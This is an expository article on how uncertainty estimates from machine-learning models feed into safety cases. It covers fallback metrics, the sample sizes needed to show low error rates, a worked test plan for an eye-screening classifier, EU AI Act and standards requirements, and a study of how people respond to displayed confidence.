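Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, stress that only a whole system can be safe or unsafe. A network that misses a pedestrian may do no harm if the car's radar detects her, and a perfect network is no help if the brakes respond too late. They also want engineers to list faults in much more detail than "false negative". Missing a pedestrian and missing a bicycle are separate faults, and so are mistaking a car for a pedestrian and a pedestrian for a car. An AUROC over all errors can't support a claim about any one of these faults, because it can be high even if the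 estimator flags the harmless errors and misses the dangerous ones.

### Handovers, alarms and planners

The most common use of an uncertainty estimate is to switch a system to a fallback when the model isn't certain. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues) proposes two measures for such a system. The *remaining error rate* is the share of all cases in which the model is certain but wrong, and the *remaining accuracy rate* is the share in which it is certain and right. Both matter because a model that is never certain makes no dangerous errors but leaves the system permanently in fallback. On handwritten digits, an ensemble could cut the remaining error rate from 0.3% to below 0.1% and lose only a few correct answers.

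*Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues) shows what can happen when evaluators leave out the second measure. The model it tested labels terrain for a search-and-rescue robot, and its ECE was 0.448 on simulated scenes and 0.035 on real photographs. The model labelled 1% of the pixels in the real photographs, compared with 6% in the simulation. It was nearly always right about that 1%, and its ECE looked much better on the photographs because the unlabelled pixels were not included.

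An estimate can also work as an alarm that detects faults while the system runs. Engineers then need its *diagnostic coverage*, the share of faults it detects. If a model is wrong in 1% of cases and the alarm detects 99% of those errors, 1 case in 10,000 has an undetected error.

A planner, the part of a self-driving car that chooses its path, can use the probabilities themselves. The National Academies give the example of a car whose cameras can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may let it recognise the object. The correct order is enough for a handover based on ranking, but a planner can't properly weigh a collision against a delay without accurate probabilities.

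### Thirty thousand cases without a mistake

Suppose the safety case claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of a model's confident answers are wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent answers are all right is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, the evaluator finds the p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. About 300 clean cases support a limit of 1%, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Every error in the test raises the requirement:

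| Errors found | Upper 95% limit on the error rate | Cases needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

The evaluator has to choose the number of cases beforehand, because these limits don't hold if she keeps adding cases until the model passes. A good model can also easily fail. With a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error.

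If the claim concerns a group that makes up 1% of the data, a random sample needs about 3 million cases to include 30,000 from that group. An evaluator who can recruit people from the group directly needs only the 30,000. Direct recruitment works for a known group, such as patients over 80, but not for one that nobody has identified. Both figures count only confident answers, so they double if the model is confident in half the cases.

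At such low error rates, errors in the labels also become a problem. If the recorded diagnosis is wrong once in 1,000 cases, 30,000 cases contain about 30 wrong labels, so a flawless model would appear to make about 30 mistakes. Experts can re-examine every apparent error, but they will still miss cases where the label and the model are wrong in the same way.

Safety engineers often want much lower error rates than this. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, George Pappas, who chaired the study committee, contrasts the 95% or 97% performance that may satisfy machine-learning researchers with the one-in-a-billion error rate that engineers would like. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 3 billion cases without an error.

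Engineers can instead combine safeguards. If two detectors each miss 1 object in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same object once in 100 million. But if fog affects both, and the second detector misses 1% of the objects the first missed, both will miss 1 object in a million. An uncertainty estimate from the same network as the answer is a doubtful second safeguard, because whatever caused a wrong answer may also have made the uncertainty estimate too low.

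Dividing the claim in two doesn't necessarily save data either. To show that an alarm catches at least 99% of errors, the evaluator needs about 300 errors, all of them caught. If the model is wrong in 1% of cases, finding 300 errors takes about 30,000 cases. She can collect difficult cases from elsewhere, but then she has to argue that the errors in them resemble those the model will make in use.

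### A test plan for an eye-screening model

*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila et al., 2022) recommends turning requirements into acceptance criteria before choosing an estimator or designing the tests. In one example, a factory wants fewer than 1 in 10,000 products to leave with a defect, and human inspectors check the products the model is unsure about.

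The same approach works for a medical classifier. For example, a programme might photograph the eyes of 50,000 people with diabetes every year, 5% of whom need to see a specialist. Human graders currently read every photograph. Under a proposed change, a model would clear patients with a reported risk below 0.5%, about 60% of the total, so that graders can concentrate on the others. The main hazard is that the model clears someone who then loses sight to a treatable disease.

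The programme requires that fewer than 2 in 1,000 cleared patients have the disease. This limit can't be derived from statistics. It allows up to 60 missed patients among the 30,000 whom the model clears each year, and doctors and patients have to decide whether saving the graders' time is worth that. Under the earlier rule for choosing a cutoff, 0.5% means that a missed case is counted as 200 times as harmful as an unnecessary reading. Sixty missed cases then count as much as 12,000 unnecessary readings, which is fewer than the 30,000 readings the model saves.

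Before anyone looks at results, the team writes down a plan like this:

| Stage | What the team does | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Lists the patients, clinics and cameras the model is for | Graders read the photographs of everyone else |
| Main test | Checks 10,000 patients whom the model would clear | At most 12 have the disease |
| Cutoff | Checks 2,000 patients with a reported risk of 0.4–0.5% | At most 12 have the disease |
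| Named groups | Checks 5,000 cleared patients per group, such as those with cataracts | At most 4 in each group have the disease |
| Shifted data | Repeats the main test at two clinics with different cameras | At most 12 at each clinic have the disease |
| Usefulness | Counts how many patients the model would clear | At least half of all patients |
| Silent trial | Runs the model on new patients for three months and hides its results from staff | At most 8 of about 7,500 cleared patients have the disease |
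| Monitoring | Has graders re-read a random tenth of the cleared photographs | Fewer than 5 misses in a calendar year |

In the tests on cleared patients, each number is the most misses that would keep the upper 95% limit on the miss rate below 0.2%. Near the cutoff, where the risk should be higher, the test uses a threshold of 1% instead. A model with a true miss rate of 0.1% passes the main test about 79% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.2% passes about 4% of the time.

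The group tests are harder to pass because each includes fewer patients. The same model with a miss rate of 0.1% would fail the test in any given group more than half the time. If the model fails in a group, or the team can't find 5,000 cleared patients in it, the standard stays the same and graders continue to read that group's photographs.

The National Academies recommend that a system's verifiers work separately from its developers and set their own requirements for test data. In this case, the verifiers would also need a reference diagnosis that doesn't rest on one grader's opinion. Two graders could read each photograph, a specialist could settle disagreements, and a sample of patients could have full eye examinations.

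During the silent trial, the model runs on the real mix of patients and cameras, but nobody acts on its output. The outcomes are therefore those that would occur without the model, so treatment prompted by a correct prediction can't make it look wrong. The trial can't show how staff will respond to the results. The programme could test that next by showing graders the model's reports while they still read every photograph.

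Once the model is in use, the graders re-read 3,000 cleared photographs a year. If the miss rate is 0.05%, they will find one or two misses a year on average, with a 2% chance of five or more. If the rate jumps to 1%, they should find five within about two months. A rise to 0.2% is harder to detect, with only about a 71% chance of finding the five misses that trigger the rule within a year. The team also decides in advance who can withdraw the model, and that graders will then go back to reading every photograph. After a new camera or a software update, the team repeats the silent trial.

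### What the law and the standards require

The EU's AI Act will require parts of such a plan for the systems it classes as *high-risk*. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, developers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" and reduce risks until the remaining risk from each hazard "is judged to be acceptable". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page, systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", which developers must declare in the instructions for use. The instructions must also describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate" and help users interpret the output where applicable, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page.

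None of these three articles sets a number or mentions calibration. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025) explains that useful general criteria are difficult to derive because high-risk systems and their uses vary so much. It suggests more detailed guidance for particular areas of risk. Until such guidance exists, two developers could satisfy the same wording with very different limits.

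A July 2026 amendment postponed the act's high-risk obligations, including the accuracy rule (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the act itself lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, also leaves manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D by how much rigour they need. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain that such standards usually don't require a failure rate for software, because software faults are reproducible and engineers should fix them rather than count how often they occur. The standards instead prescribe development and testing procedures for each grade. Neural networks don't fit this scheme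 well. They are software, but their failures look random in practice because moving a pedestrian slightly within a picture can change the answer.

NIST, the US standards institute, has published guidance on a different uncertainty, that of the test result. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A hospital needs to know the accuracy on the wider population, which has a wider confidence interval because the benchmark contains only some of the possible questions. Asking the same 200 questions a thousand times would show how well a model does on those questions, but would leave its accuracy on other questions uncertain. NIST has also published draft practices for testing language models. According to ExecutiveGov,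 the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalizing a result beyond what the benchmark covers. Neither document sets a pass mark, based on NIST's and ExecutiveGov's descriptions.

The National Academies come closest to setting a requirement for uncertainty estimates. They conclude that machine-learning components in safety-critical systems need to report calibrated uncertainty, and that the calibration data should match the cases the system will meet in use as closely as possible, but they set no numerical limit. They also find that general performance metrics are usually not enough to evaluate safety.

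### What people do with the number

A valid estimate can still fail if the people who see it misuse it. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 members of the public to judge from a short profile whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from a model that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. One group saw the model's confidence in each answer, and another saw how accurate it had been for similar people.

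The researchers chose the model's eight mistakes so that the displayed reliability was misleadingly high for half of them and suitably low for the other half. The last two columns show the odds of following each kind of wrong advice, relative to the group that saw only the model's answer:

| What participants saw | Average score | Wrong advice, high reliability shown | Wrong advice, low reliability shown |
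|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.780 | – | – |
| Answer only | 0.790 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy (80%) | 0.796 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Answer and confidence | 0.825 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 0.815 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

(For the groups that saw only the answer or the overall accuracy, the column headings describe what the other groups saw for the same cases.)

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without a model. They were more willing to overrule the model when the displayed figure was low, but also more willing to accept its mistakes when the figure was high. Showing people an uncertainty estimate therefore makes errors in that estimate more consequential, which is a reason to validate it first.

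*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies these results to physicians and concludes that stating overall accuracy "did not improve decisions at all", but the original data are less clear. People told the overall accuracy scored 0.016 higher than people without a model, with a standard error of 0.017, so a gain of up to about 0.05 is still plausible. They scored 0.019 lower than people shown accuracy on similar cases, but that difference could easily be chance. The paper also describes information about similar cases as especially valuable when the model is wrong but confident. In the original study, this information made people more likely to follow confident but wrong advice than seeing the model's answer alone did, though perhaps less likely than seeing a confidence score did.

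The study has other limits as a guide to medicine. Behzad and colleagues recruited the group without a model separately, so they did not randomly assign participants to work with or without one. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which helps people discover when to trust a model. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a decision was right, or never find out.

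### Using an estimate that falls short

The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components don't meet safety-critical standards, partly because they rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. Some of these assumptions, such as that the training data included every important kind of variation, can't be checked before deployment. This is a strong argument against letting an uncertainty estimate replace a safeguard.

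Limited evidence is a weaker argument against using an uncertainty estimate to add a safeguard. Suppose the graders in the eye-screening programme miss 50 of the 2,500 patients with the disease each year. The model now clears nobody, but the photographs to which it assigns the highest probability of disease go to a second grader. If these include half of the missed patients, and the second grader recognises 80% of them, the programme finds 20 more patients a year. The model's probabilities could be badly calibrated, since only their order matters here. A patient the model fails to flag is no worse off than before, so the programme doesn't need thousands of cases without an error to justify trying it, and waiting for better evidence would mean missing those 20 patients each year.

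This assumes that the first graders stay as careful as they were before the second check was added. The second reading recovers 40% of the misses, so if the first graders relax and their misses rise from 50 to 83, or from 2% of patients with the disease to 3.3%, the benefit disappears. If their misses rise further, the programme misses more patients than it did without the second check. Testing the model alone can't rule this out, so the programme has to measure how well the first graders read with and without the second check.

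How soon errors are discovered also matters. The National Academies point out that a self-driving car can detect within seconds where a pedestrian actually went. Engineers can therefore keep correcting its estimates. In eye screening, a patient whom the model wrongly clears may not notice anything for years, and the programme won't discover the error in that time unless someone re-reads her photograph.
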